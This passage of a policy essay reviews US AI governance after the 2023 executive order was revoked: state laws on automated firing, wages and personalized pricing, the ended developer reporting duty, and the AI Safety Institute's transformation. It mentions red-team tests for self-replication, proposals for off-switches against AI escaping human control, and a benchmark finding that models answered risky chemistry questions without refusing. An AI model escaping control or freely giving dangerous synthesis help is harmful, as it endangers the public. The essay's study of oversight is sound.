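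This check is modest because the reviewer may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner missed half of the packer's parcels, the reviewer could look at the scanner's records and see the same low count. The packer could point out the mistake, but learns about the program only when dismissed, and the law provides no formal appeal. SB 7's advance notice would at least have given workers a chance to question the system earlier.

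The enforcement rules are somewhat more favorable to workers. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. California's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases. The penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can also award punitive damages. The law gives workers no express right to sue. A union contract can waive the law's protections, but only explicitly and only if the contract itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

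Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored SB 947, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties. Human oversight had also been one of the Labor Department's principles. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that at the signing Newsom criticized Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules and said California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". The unions clearly influenced the law. Its link to the revocation is weaker, because Newsom was complaining about rules that Washington had never enacted, and the 2023 order had never restricted firing by software at private companies.

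### Individualized wages and Colorado's veto

Some employers use software to set pay as well as to monitor performance. The practice is hard to see because a single program rarely sets the wage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes ordinary payroll and scheduling software in which thresholds, automatic deductions and edits to recorded hours change what people earn. Software might also set pay more directly. For example, a staffing app might offer one nurse less than another for the same shift because its data suggest that the first nurse will accept it.

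In 2026, Colorado's legislature passed House Bill 26-1210, which would have prohibited companies from using surveillance data and automated systems to set an individual's wage or price and made violations a deceptive trade practice. The workers' rights group Towards Justice and the ACLU of Colorado testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1210* (2026). The trade group TechNet and other business groups argued that the bill's definitions would cover loyalty discounts and expose companies to disproportionate litigation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado HB 26-1210 Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing and Wage Setting* (2026).

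Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June. According to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he objected that it would cover "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and would punish companies for lower prices as well as higher ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that it exempted a long list of discounts. Part of Polis's objection concerned only prices, but the wage ban failed too because legislators had put wages and prices in one bill.

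Colorado employers will still have to disclose automated tools that materially influence pay decisions, under a separate state law on automated decisions that takes effect in 2027. Disclosure does not stop an employer from paying workers less. New York legislators have proposed a ban on "algorithmic wage-setting", but no state appears to have enacted one.

### Personalized prices

Consumer groups had more success on pricing. They object to what they call surveillance pricing, in which a company uses a person's browsing history, location or income to set an individual price. This differs from dynamic pricing, in which a price changes for everyone, such as when demand rises. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills in 2026 on using data to set prices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), and three states enacted broad laws.

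| State | Sellers covered by the ban | Main rule | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food stores and delivery services | No use of personal data to raise the price of untaxed food | Attorney general, after 45 days to fix the problem | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and restaurant or grocery delivery services | No personalized prices, with exceptions for discounts and costs | Attorney general | February 2027 |
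| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries | No personalized grocery prices, with fewer exceptions | Attorney general, or customers suing for triple damages | August 2027 |

The Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey laws would generally prohibit a large supermarket's app from charging one shopper $5 for cereal that costs others $4 because her data suggest that she won't compare prices. The laws differ if the app instead offers her the cereal for $3 to win her back after a long absence. Maryland allows the discount, Connecticut allows it if the store posts the terms, and New Jersey allows it only if the store offers it on public, uniform terms. Polis's concern about banning discounts was therefore a real drafting problem, but other states addressed it.

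New York already required businesses to disclose algorithmic pricing under a 2025 law. In June 2026 its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban personalized prices on far more than groceries. In *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026), Consumer Reports called on Governor Kathy Hochul to strengthen and sign the bill. In *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project asked her to restore customers' right to sue, which legislators had removed. Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New York City's council approved its own ban in November, according to Berthiaume's *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (2026).

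California's surveillance pricing bill, AB 2564, passed both houses but died when the session ended on 31 August 2026, before the Assembly held the final vote on the Senate's changes. In *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear*, the California advocacy group Consumer Watchdog blamed "fear mongering" about small businesses. The California Retailers Association told Gizmodo that it hoped to start next year with the points the two sides agreed on (*California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*).

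These laws are weak evidence about the revocation, because the 2023 order contained no rule on personalized prices. The federal work on such pricing came from the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden's order did not control. Some states have also restricted algorithms that help competitors coordinate prices or rents, but those laws extend antitrust rules and address a different harm.

### Which demands became law

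Workers gained most in California. Besides SB 947, Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and AB 1331, which generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Maine now requires employers to tell staff before monitoring them, joining Connecticut, Delaware and New York, according to Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York*. Most of these rules restrict particular kinds of monitoring or require notice, and employers can still track productivity closely.

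On job loss, unions mostly won disclosure requirements. When AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, California's SB 951 requires employers to disclose its role in the advance notice they already give, but they can still proceed with the layoff. Public employees got firmer protection. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists among its victories a ban on the California State University replacing its faculty with AI and a requirement that public school employees and contractors be human. It also lists AB 1609, which helps both workers and customers by requiring businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

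Consumers won limits on personalized prices in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, but Newsom vetoed a ban on selling sensitive personal data, as Consumer Reports noted in *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*. Workers did not win a ban on individualized wages, and none of California's new workplace laws directly limits the pace of work. Unions also did not gain a general right to bargain over whether an employer adopts AI. That right would probably require an act of Congress.

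## AI safety groups on lost reporting and the AI Safety Institute

AI safety groups valued the 2023 order chiefly because it gave the government a way to learn early about dangers that companies found when testing new AI models. A company may find that its model can break into widely used software or help an amateur make a biological weapon, and outsiders may not know until the company publishes the result or releases the model. If officials learn of the danger only then, someone may already be misusing the model. With earlier notice, they can warn the operators of vulnerable systems and prepare for the attacks that the model makes easier.

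The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected compulsory reports from AI developers. The AI Safety Institute, part of the department's standards agency, NIST, tested models that companies shared voluntarily. The revocation ended the compulsory reports. The institute stayed open, but its future was uncertain.

### The reporting duty

The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the bureau.

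Because of this legal basis, the bureau's case for reporting reads more like defense planning than AI safety. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software would come to rely on powerful AI models, so the government needed to know who was building the models, how reliable they were and how well developers protected them. It raised the safety groups' main concern last, that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons.

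The reports had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, the order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies also had to describe what they had done to reduce the risks.

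Accountable Tech complained in its *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* that developers would no longer have to test for security threats or report them. The complaint about reporting is clearly right, but the one about testing is less clear because Biden's order did not expressly require companies to run these tests.

The bureau began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed to replace this with a regular system:

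1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about training plans, security, the ownership of model weights, test results and other safety matters. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
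4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters.

The proposed rule also changed some of the conditions that the order had set.

| | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same threshold |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
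| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, network faster than 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, network faster than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly |

A company that planned to start a very large training run on 1 September would have to notify the bureau by 15 April, because that notification covered plans up to 15 October. If the bureau sent its questions promptly, the government would know about the run and the company's plans for securing it more than three months before training began.

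Companies would report test results only once they had a model to test, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required them to do so before releasing it. A company that finished testing in late July and released its model in August might not have to report the results until after its October notification. This was a serious gap for safety groups, who wanted early warning above all.

### What the government received

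Companies sent the bureau information in response to the 2024 survey, but that information is not public because the Defense Production Act makes such submissions confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* reported that little was known about how the exchanges worked in practice.

Companies' replies to the bureau probably included few test results for models above the threshold, though they may have contained more about planned models, security and computing clusters. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that 10^26 operations still exceeded the computation behind "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The estimate is vague for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but confidentiality may have prevented it from being more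 precise.

The regular reporting system never started. Public comments were due by 11 October 2024. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds. The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in November. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the revocation halted both the rulemaking and the duty to submit test results.

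Safety groups therefore lost a legal duty that had produced one known survey, and a proposed system of regular reporting. The proposed system mattered more for the future because more models would have crossed the threshold as developers used more computation.

Some of Trump's supporters saw this oversight as a burden. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, had warned in 2024 that the United States would "deliberately hamstring" itself through onerous regulation while China pressed ahead. The bureau estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau had an interest in a low estimate, but even ten times the hours would be a small expense for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

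A better objection to the reporting requirement is the risk of a leak. The bureau would have held the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American developer. It called this information "extremely sensitive" and was still asking for advice on how to store it. Someone who broke into its files could have learned a great deal about how to steal a model.

### Safety groups after the revocation

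The first response from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, was measured. Writing for the group in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie noted that developers of frontier models no longer had to share safety test results with the government. But the group's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said there was still "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy", dating back to Trump's first term. The effect on agencies would depend on what Trump told them to do next, and Gastfriend expected national security to be a priority.

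This position was reasonable in January, when Trump had not yet issued the replacement order, the institute was still operating, and an administration worried about China had its own reasons to want information about powerful models. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology was even less worried, and told the Associated Press that the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded". Her point did not apply to developer reporting, which was a continuing duty.

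Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more worried about how companies would react. He told the IAPP that the revocation would embolden them to pause safety measures and perhaps resist working with safety institutes around the world. The industry had long argued that it could adopt many AI governance principles voluntarily, and Venkatasubramanian said the country was now in "a live experiment to see if this is true".

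Supporters of the revocation struggled to say what was wrong with the order's safety provisions. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, attended Trump's inaugural festivities and welcomed the new administration's tone. He called the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and said he strongly agreed with some parts.

### Why the institute survived

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, at an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco by January 2025, including computer scientists and cybersecurity experts recruited from places such as Stanford and MIT. They concentrated on risks to public safety and national security. Frazier wrote that Biden had intended the institute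 to ensure that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society. The institute had a small staff for that task and no power to make companies cooperate.

The institute survived the revocation because the 2023 order had not created it. The order directed NIST as a whole to write testing guidelines. MeriTalk reported that a separate national security memorandum had made the institute industry's "primary port of contact" in the government. But Congress had never written the institute into law, so the administration could still shrink or close it.

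The AI Safety Institute also lost its director, Elizabeth Kelly, who announced her departure in early February. She said that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST's director had left at the start of the year.

### The planned cuts of February 2025

On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal agencies. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was new. The Fortune article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) said the AI Safety Institute seemed "effectively done for".

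Jason Green-Lowe, head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to tell when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks. He argued that they would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security.

Brad Carson and Reeve Givens appealed more to the administration's own goals. Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Reeve Givens said that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive, because the whole industry benefited from having someone coordinate safety work. Her argument was well suited to Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, who had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

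Carson's language was much stronger than his organization's had been a month earlier. Losing the staff was arguably a more serious threat than losing the reporting rule, because a later administration can reissue a rule in months but may need years to rebuild a team of specialists whom private companies want to hire.

It is unclear how many of the institute's staff left. The February reports described a plan for NIST as a whole, and Carson and Green-Lowe were reacting to that plan rather than to completed dismissals. A later Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), mentions departures but not how many there were or when they happened.

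### From safety to standards

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had made a similar change that February, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The British government said the body would no longer work on bias or disinformation.

The American center kept much of its earlier work after it was renamed. In July 2026 Reuters described it as responsible for testing unreleased models from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for vulnerabilities and for assessing the risks of advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Its remit also included limiting how American adversaries could use AI. The first two tasks are close to what the institute did under Biden, and the third fits Trump's emphasis on competition.

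The companies' continued cooperation counts against part of Venkatasubramanian's prediction. At least in the United States, the best-known developers kept working with the government's testers, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But this cooperation was voluntary, so it shows little about what a company would do if it had a result it wanted to hide, which is when a reporting duty matters most.

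The center also continued some of the institute's technical projects. In February 2025, the month of the planned cuts, the institute and Scale had announced a partnership to develop tests of AI models. The first test, DualChem, appeared 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government chose. The answers, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, could be used for good or harm.

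Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best models about 67 percent. More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although researchers had expected them to. They usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. Safety groups had wanted the government to have this kind of information. Scale also kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models to pass.

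### The center's standing in late 2026

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a report in The Hill that PYMNTS relayed. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his NIST post. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, although the work was close to the center's field.

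The center had much firmer support in Congress. The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed $20 million a year through 2032, then offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million because the lower figure was "insufficient" for the center's duties. He withdrew the amendment after the chairman promised to settle the amount later.

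Congress had provided the center with up to $10 million for 2026. ABC News put this at about an eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart, even though the largest American AI developers are far ahead of Britain's. The center had also stopped publishing its AI safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as part of the federal government's wider adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). More significantly, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would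 answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

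### Was the institute finished?

Almost two years after the revocation, the institute's successor still tests unreleased models, and both parties on the House science committee want to make it permanent. The prediction that the institute was finished was therefore wrong, but it was understandable, because most of the staff were on probation and the reported cuts targeted probationary workers. Meyer also hedged it, writing that the cuts "may prove fatal".

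Green-Lowe's narrower fear, that the government would lose its ability to spot dangerous models, is harder to judge. Leading developers cooperate with the center, but $10 million a year is a small budget for keeping up with them, and frequent changes of director make planning and recruiting harder. Without a staff count or recent public reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the center's testers have become more or less capable since January 2025.

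Green-Lowe and Carson worried about job cuts, and in February 2025 neither raised the possibility that the center would survive under closer political control. That control could serve the safety groups' original aim, since a warning is more useful if it reaches people who can act on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's June 2026 order expanded voluntary oversight of frontier models. The order gives the White House more reason to want the center's results.

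Officials could ignore or soften an unwelcome finding without outsiders knowing. Biden's reporting system had a similar weakness, because developers' reports were confidential. The institute published evaluations that outsiders could check, but the center no longer publishes them.

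## How the critics' priorities differed

Civil-rights and AI safety groups both wanted AI systems tested before they hurt people, but had different systems in mind. If a landlord's screening program rejected far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar records, a civil-rights group would want the landlord to check the program's results and let rejected applicants appeal. A safety group would worry more about whether a general-purpose model being trained by a large laboratory could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Appeals can't prevent a pandemic, so the safety group would want the laboratory to test the model before releasing it.

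| | Civil-rights groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most important harm | Discrimination and wrong decisions about jobs, housing, credit, benefits and policing | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI |
| Who suffers it | Particular people, often from groups that already face discrimination | Potentially anyone, including whole countries |
| Whom to regulate | Mainly the company or agency that uses a system | Mainly the company that makes a model |
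| Evidence | Documented cases and unequal results | Tests of what a model can do, and forecasts |
| Remedy | Bias tests, notice, appeals and enforcement of civil-rights law | Tests before release, incident reports, better security and limits on the most dangerous models |

Some groups depart from these tendencies. For instance, some civil-rights groups want duties on the company that makes a model as well as the one that uses it, because a bank can't easily correct a biased lending model that it bought.

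### Four answers to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into the AI action plan Trump had ordered, and both civil-rights and AI safety groups replied. Their replies are easier to compare than their January statements, in which each group reacted to the loss it cared about most.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) focused on the government's own use of AI. It asked agencies to test systems for bias against protected groups, offer notice and an appeal in high-risk cases, and tell criminal defendants when AI had produced evidence or leads against them. It also wanted an independent body with access to classified information to oversee AI in national security. For private companies, CDT mostly wanted agencies to use powers they already had, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue companies that sell AI unfit for its purpose.

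The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), writing with the Japanese American Citizens League and the National Consumer Law Center, wanted more binding rules, including compulsory impact assessments and independent audits, with enforcement against noncompliance. It also asked the government to encourage the search for "less discriminatory algorithms". For example, if two lending models predict defaults equally well, the lender should use the one that rejects fewer Black applicants.

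The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) made the boldest requests. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, wanted a mandatory off-switch in all advanced AI and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. It also proposed export controls on the most dangerous models and wanted the chips that run them to stop working unless an authorized server kept renewing their license.

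Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) relied more on incentives. It put nine of its 26 recommendations under national security. Laboratories that develop leading models would have to show that they had safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, but only if they held government contracts.

| Proposal | CDT | National Fair Housing Alliance | Future of Life Institute | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
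|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for discrimination | Yes, in government systems | Yes, by developers and users | No | No |
| AI Safety Institute | Not named, but more work for NIST | Preserve it | Not named, but new tasks for NIST | Strengthen it |
| Incident reports from companies | No | No | Compulsory, within 72 hours if critical | Voluntary and confidential |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
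| Models that anyone can download | No export limits for now | Monitor the risks | Export controls on the most dangerous | Not discussed |

None of the four asked Trump to restore the regular developer reports that the revocation had ended. The Future of Life Institute came closest, asking for incident reports and for the government to have "visibility" into superintelligent systems. In January, Americans for Responsible Innovation noted the loss of compulsory reporting, but in March it asked only for voluntary reports of dangerous behavior, perhaps because it saw little point in asking Trump for something he had just abolished.

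The submissions also used different evidence. CDT cited news reports about an algorithm that cut people's health care in Arkansas and a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Safety groups had to rely more on forecasts and tests because the disasters they wanted to prevent had not yet happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that within a few years frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or deadly pathogens. Both kinds of evidence are limited, because harms can be documented only after people have suffered them and tests of a model's abilities can't show how likely anyone is to misuse it.

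*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules concerning AI. In comments of equal length, civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. The study does not separate civil-rights groups from safety groups, so it can't show which of the two supports its case better.

### Where they agreed

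Support for NIST and its AI Safety Institute was not limited to safety groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute "independent and well-funded", while the Future of Life Institute did not mention the agency's institute. The housing group also wanted AI systems evaluated for risky capabilities before release, including by outsiders, which is close to what safety groups sought.

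CDT advocated for both civil rights and AI safety. Its head, Alexandra Reeve Givens, defended the AI Safety Institute when it faced job cuts in February. In its March submission, CDT wanted NIST's standards to cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as "current, ongoing risks" such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It supported its case for NIST with a 2024 letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation.

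EPIC, a privacy group, also defended reporting and safety requirements, and in the same statement warned that existing AI was already causing significant harm to individuals and communities. Reporting can help officials address both current harms and safety risks if they ask companies about both, but they would have learned little about a landlord's screening software from the reports the 2023 order required.

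The critics also partly agreed about jobs. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Labor Department to track how AI replaces workers in each state, and Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for more vocational training. Neither group addressed the surveillance and work quotas that worried labor groups.

### National security and the language of rights

Safety groups tailored their arguments to an administration that wanted the United States to dominate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that the AI Safety Institute test foreign models, such as China's DeepSeek R1, to measure America's lead. The Future of Life Institute's response began by urging the administration to "protect the presidency" from an out-of-control AI or a rival authority. Jason Van Beek, who wrote it, had advised John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, for 20 years and presumably knew how to address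 such readers.

This approach gave officials a reason to act that didn't depend on sympathy for Biden's order, but if beating China is the aim, companies can argue that safety rules slow America down. In an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, the Future of Life Institute's own policy director, Brakel, accused leading AI companies of portraying regulation as surrender to China. Safety groups could also have put less weight on rivalry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFI* warned openly that AI threatens humanity's existence, and recommended coordinating with China as well as keeping America's technological lead.

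Neither of the two main safety submissions discussed discrimination in hiring, housing or lending. Americans for Responsible Innovation did cover some harms to individuals, including scams against older people, sexual deepfakes and loss of privacy. The Future of Life Institute mentioned the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, but only as a protector of religious freedom.

Discrimination had not been central to either group's case, so these omissions don't prove that the appeal to security displaced concern for civil rights. But they did not have to leave discrimination out to address this audience. CDT wrote to the same officials and based its argument for civil-rights safeguards on Trump's first-term AI orders. The National Fair Housing Alliance argued that America had to address bias "to be a global leader in AI". Both adapted their language but still asked for discrimination testing.

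The Future of Life Institute's wording could do more damage than its silence. It borrowed the phrase "engineered social agendas" from the replacement order and proposed that whistleblowers report companies whose systems promote them. An official who sees correcting a model's racial bias as a social agenda could use such a program against work that civil-rights groups want. When Trump signed his order against "woke" AI in July, The Leadership Conference (2025) rejected the category: "There is no such thing as woke AI." In November, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and a coalition of 33 civil-rights organizations also objected to the White House treating civil-rights safeguards as "regulatory burdens".

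### Research on the divide

Researchers are similarly divided between "AI ethics", which mostly studies harms such as discrimination, and "AI safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this division in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by looking at who writes papers together. They collected about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, they calculated that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one community.

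Roytburg and Miller also counted how many steps of co-authorship separate researchers, and the gap between safety and ethics researchers was real but modest. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each group were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

Other figures in the study suggest that the communities are less separate than the 83.1 percent implies. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence seems normal for AI research.

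In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to bridge the fields while addressing their disagreements, and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, while safety papers were more likely to attempt bridging. The 95.4 percent figure is weak evidence of hostility, because a paper that never mentions the other field counts as disengaged, and many technical papers have no reason to mention it.

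AI safety research has also grown relative to AI ethics research. *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study by Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. About 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

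Part of that contrast comes from how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They put each paper in a single category and defined ethics to include research on discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias was unlikely to count as safety. They also relied on titles and abstracts alone. Still, if the field's researchers cared much about race, they would probably mention it in more than eight abstracts.

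All three studies are about researchers, whose careers depend on particular conferences and methods. Advocacy groups can cooperate more easily, for example by signing the same letter to Congress.

### A harmful split or a real disagreement?

Roytburg and Miller argue that the split weakens both communities because each gives policymakers an incomplete account of what safe AI requires. Governments can then satisfy one side and ignore the other, as Britain did when its renamed institute kept working on security and dropped bias. Working separately also wastes expertise, because techniques that safety researchers developed to see inside a model could help auditors find the source of a discriminatory result. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, which might require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

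On the other view, the two communities disagree about what matters most, and better communication won't change that. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". By that argument, extinction comes first however serious discrimination is. Silva and Oduro reply that racism has already been catastrophic for Black people, so a definition of catastrophe that leaves it out reflects a choice about whose suffering counts.

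Many critics add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, question one version of this claim, that such talk fuels hype and investment. They suggest that ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. There also doesn't seem to be a fixed amount of public concern. An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. But the review notes that this leaves open how such talk affects funding and regulators' attention. Funding is more limited than public concern, and a small testing center has to choose which risks to study.

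Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take a middle position. They want the fields to work together on shared problems such as transparency, but accept that merging them may be neither possible nor desirable, since separate groups can pursue different ideas. The March submissions fit this view fairly well, because most of their requests were compatible. NIST could test models for both bias and weapons risks if it had the money.

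But the groups wanted opposite export rules for downloadable models, even though both worried about the power of large technology companies. The Future of Life Institute opposed any open-source exception to its export controls, because terrorists might use a powerful model to build a biological weapon. CDT said that any export limits should exempt open models, which let small companies and academics build on advanced AI without depending on a few large firms.

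## Does existing law already cover algorithmic discrimination?

Civil-rights groups wanted rules specific to AI because they thought existing law left people exposed to algorithmic discrimination. Defenders of the revocation can reply that existing law already covers it, since an employer who rejects people because of their race breaks the Civil Rights Act of 1964 whether a manager or a program makes the choice. On this view, losing the guidance that agencies wrote under the 2023 order took away no rights, because the guidance hadn't created any. Special rules for AI would then make companies pay for extra paperwork about conduct that is already illegal.

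*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, supports the first part of this argument. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the federal statutes that treats handing a hiring task to software differently from handing it to a person. Workday, which sells the software, had argued that the statutes didn't cover companies like it and that legislators should fix any gap. Lin replied that Congress had already dealt with the problem.

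Critics answer that a right does little for people who don't know they have a claim. Rejected applicants see only their own rejections. A biased pattern appears when someone compares the results of hundreds of applicants, and usually only the employer, the software company or a government agency can do that. If none of them checks, the law may cover the discrimination but go unenforced.

Agencies did little enforcement under Biden either. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025) described enforcement against AI discrimination at work as "already scarce". The loss of enforcement since January 2025 is therefore smaller than some critics implied, but the earlier scarcity also suggests that existing law alone was not leading to many cases.

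### How a disparate-impact claim works

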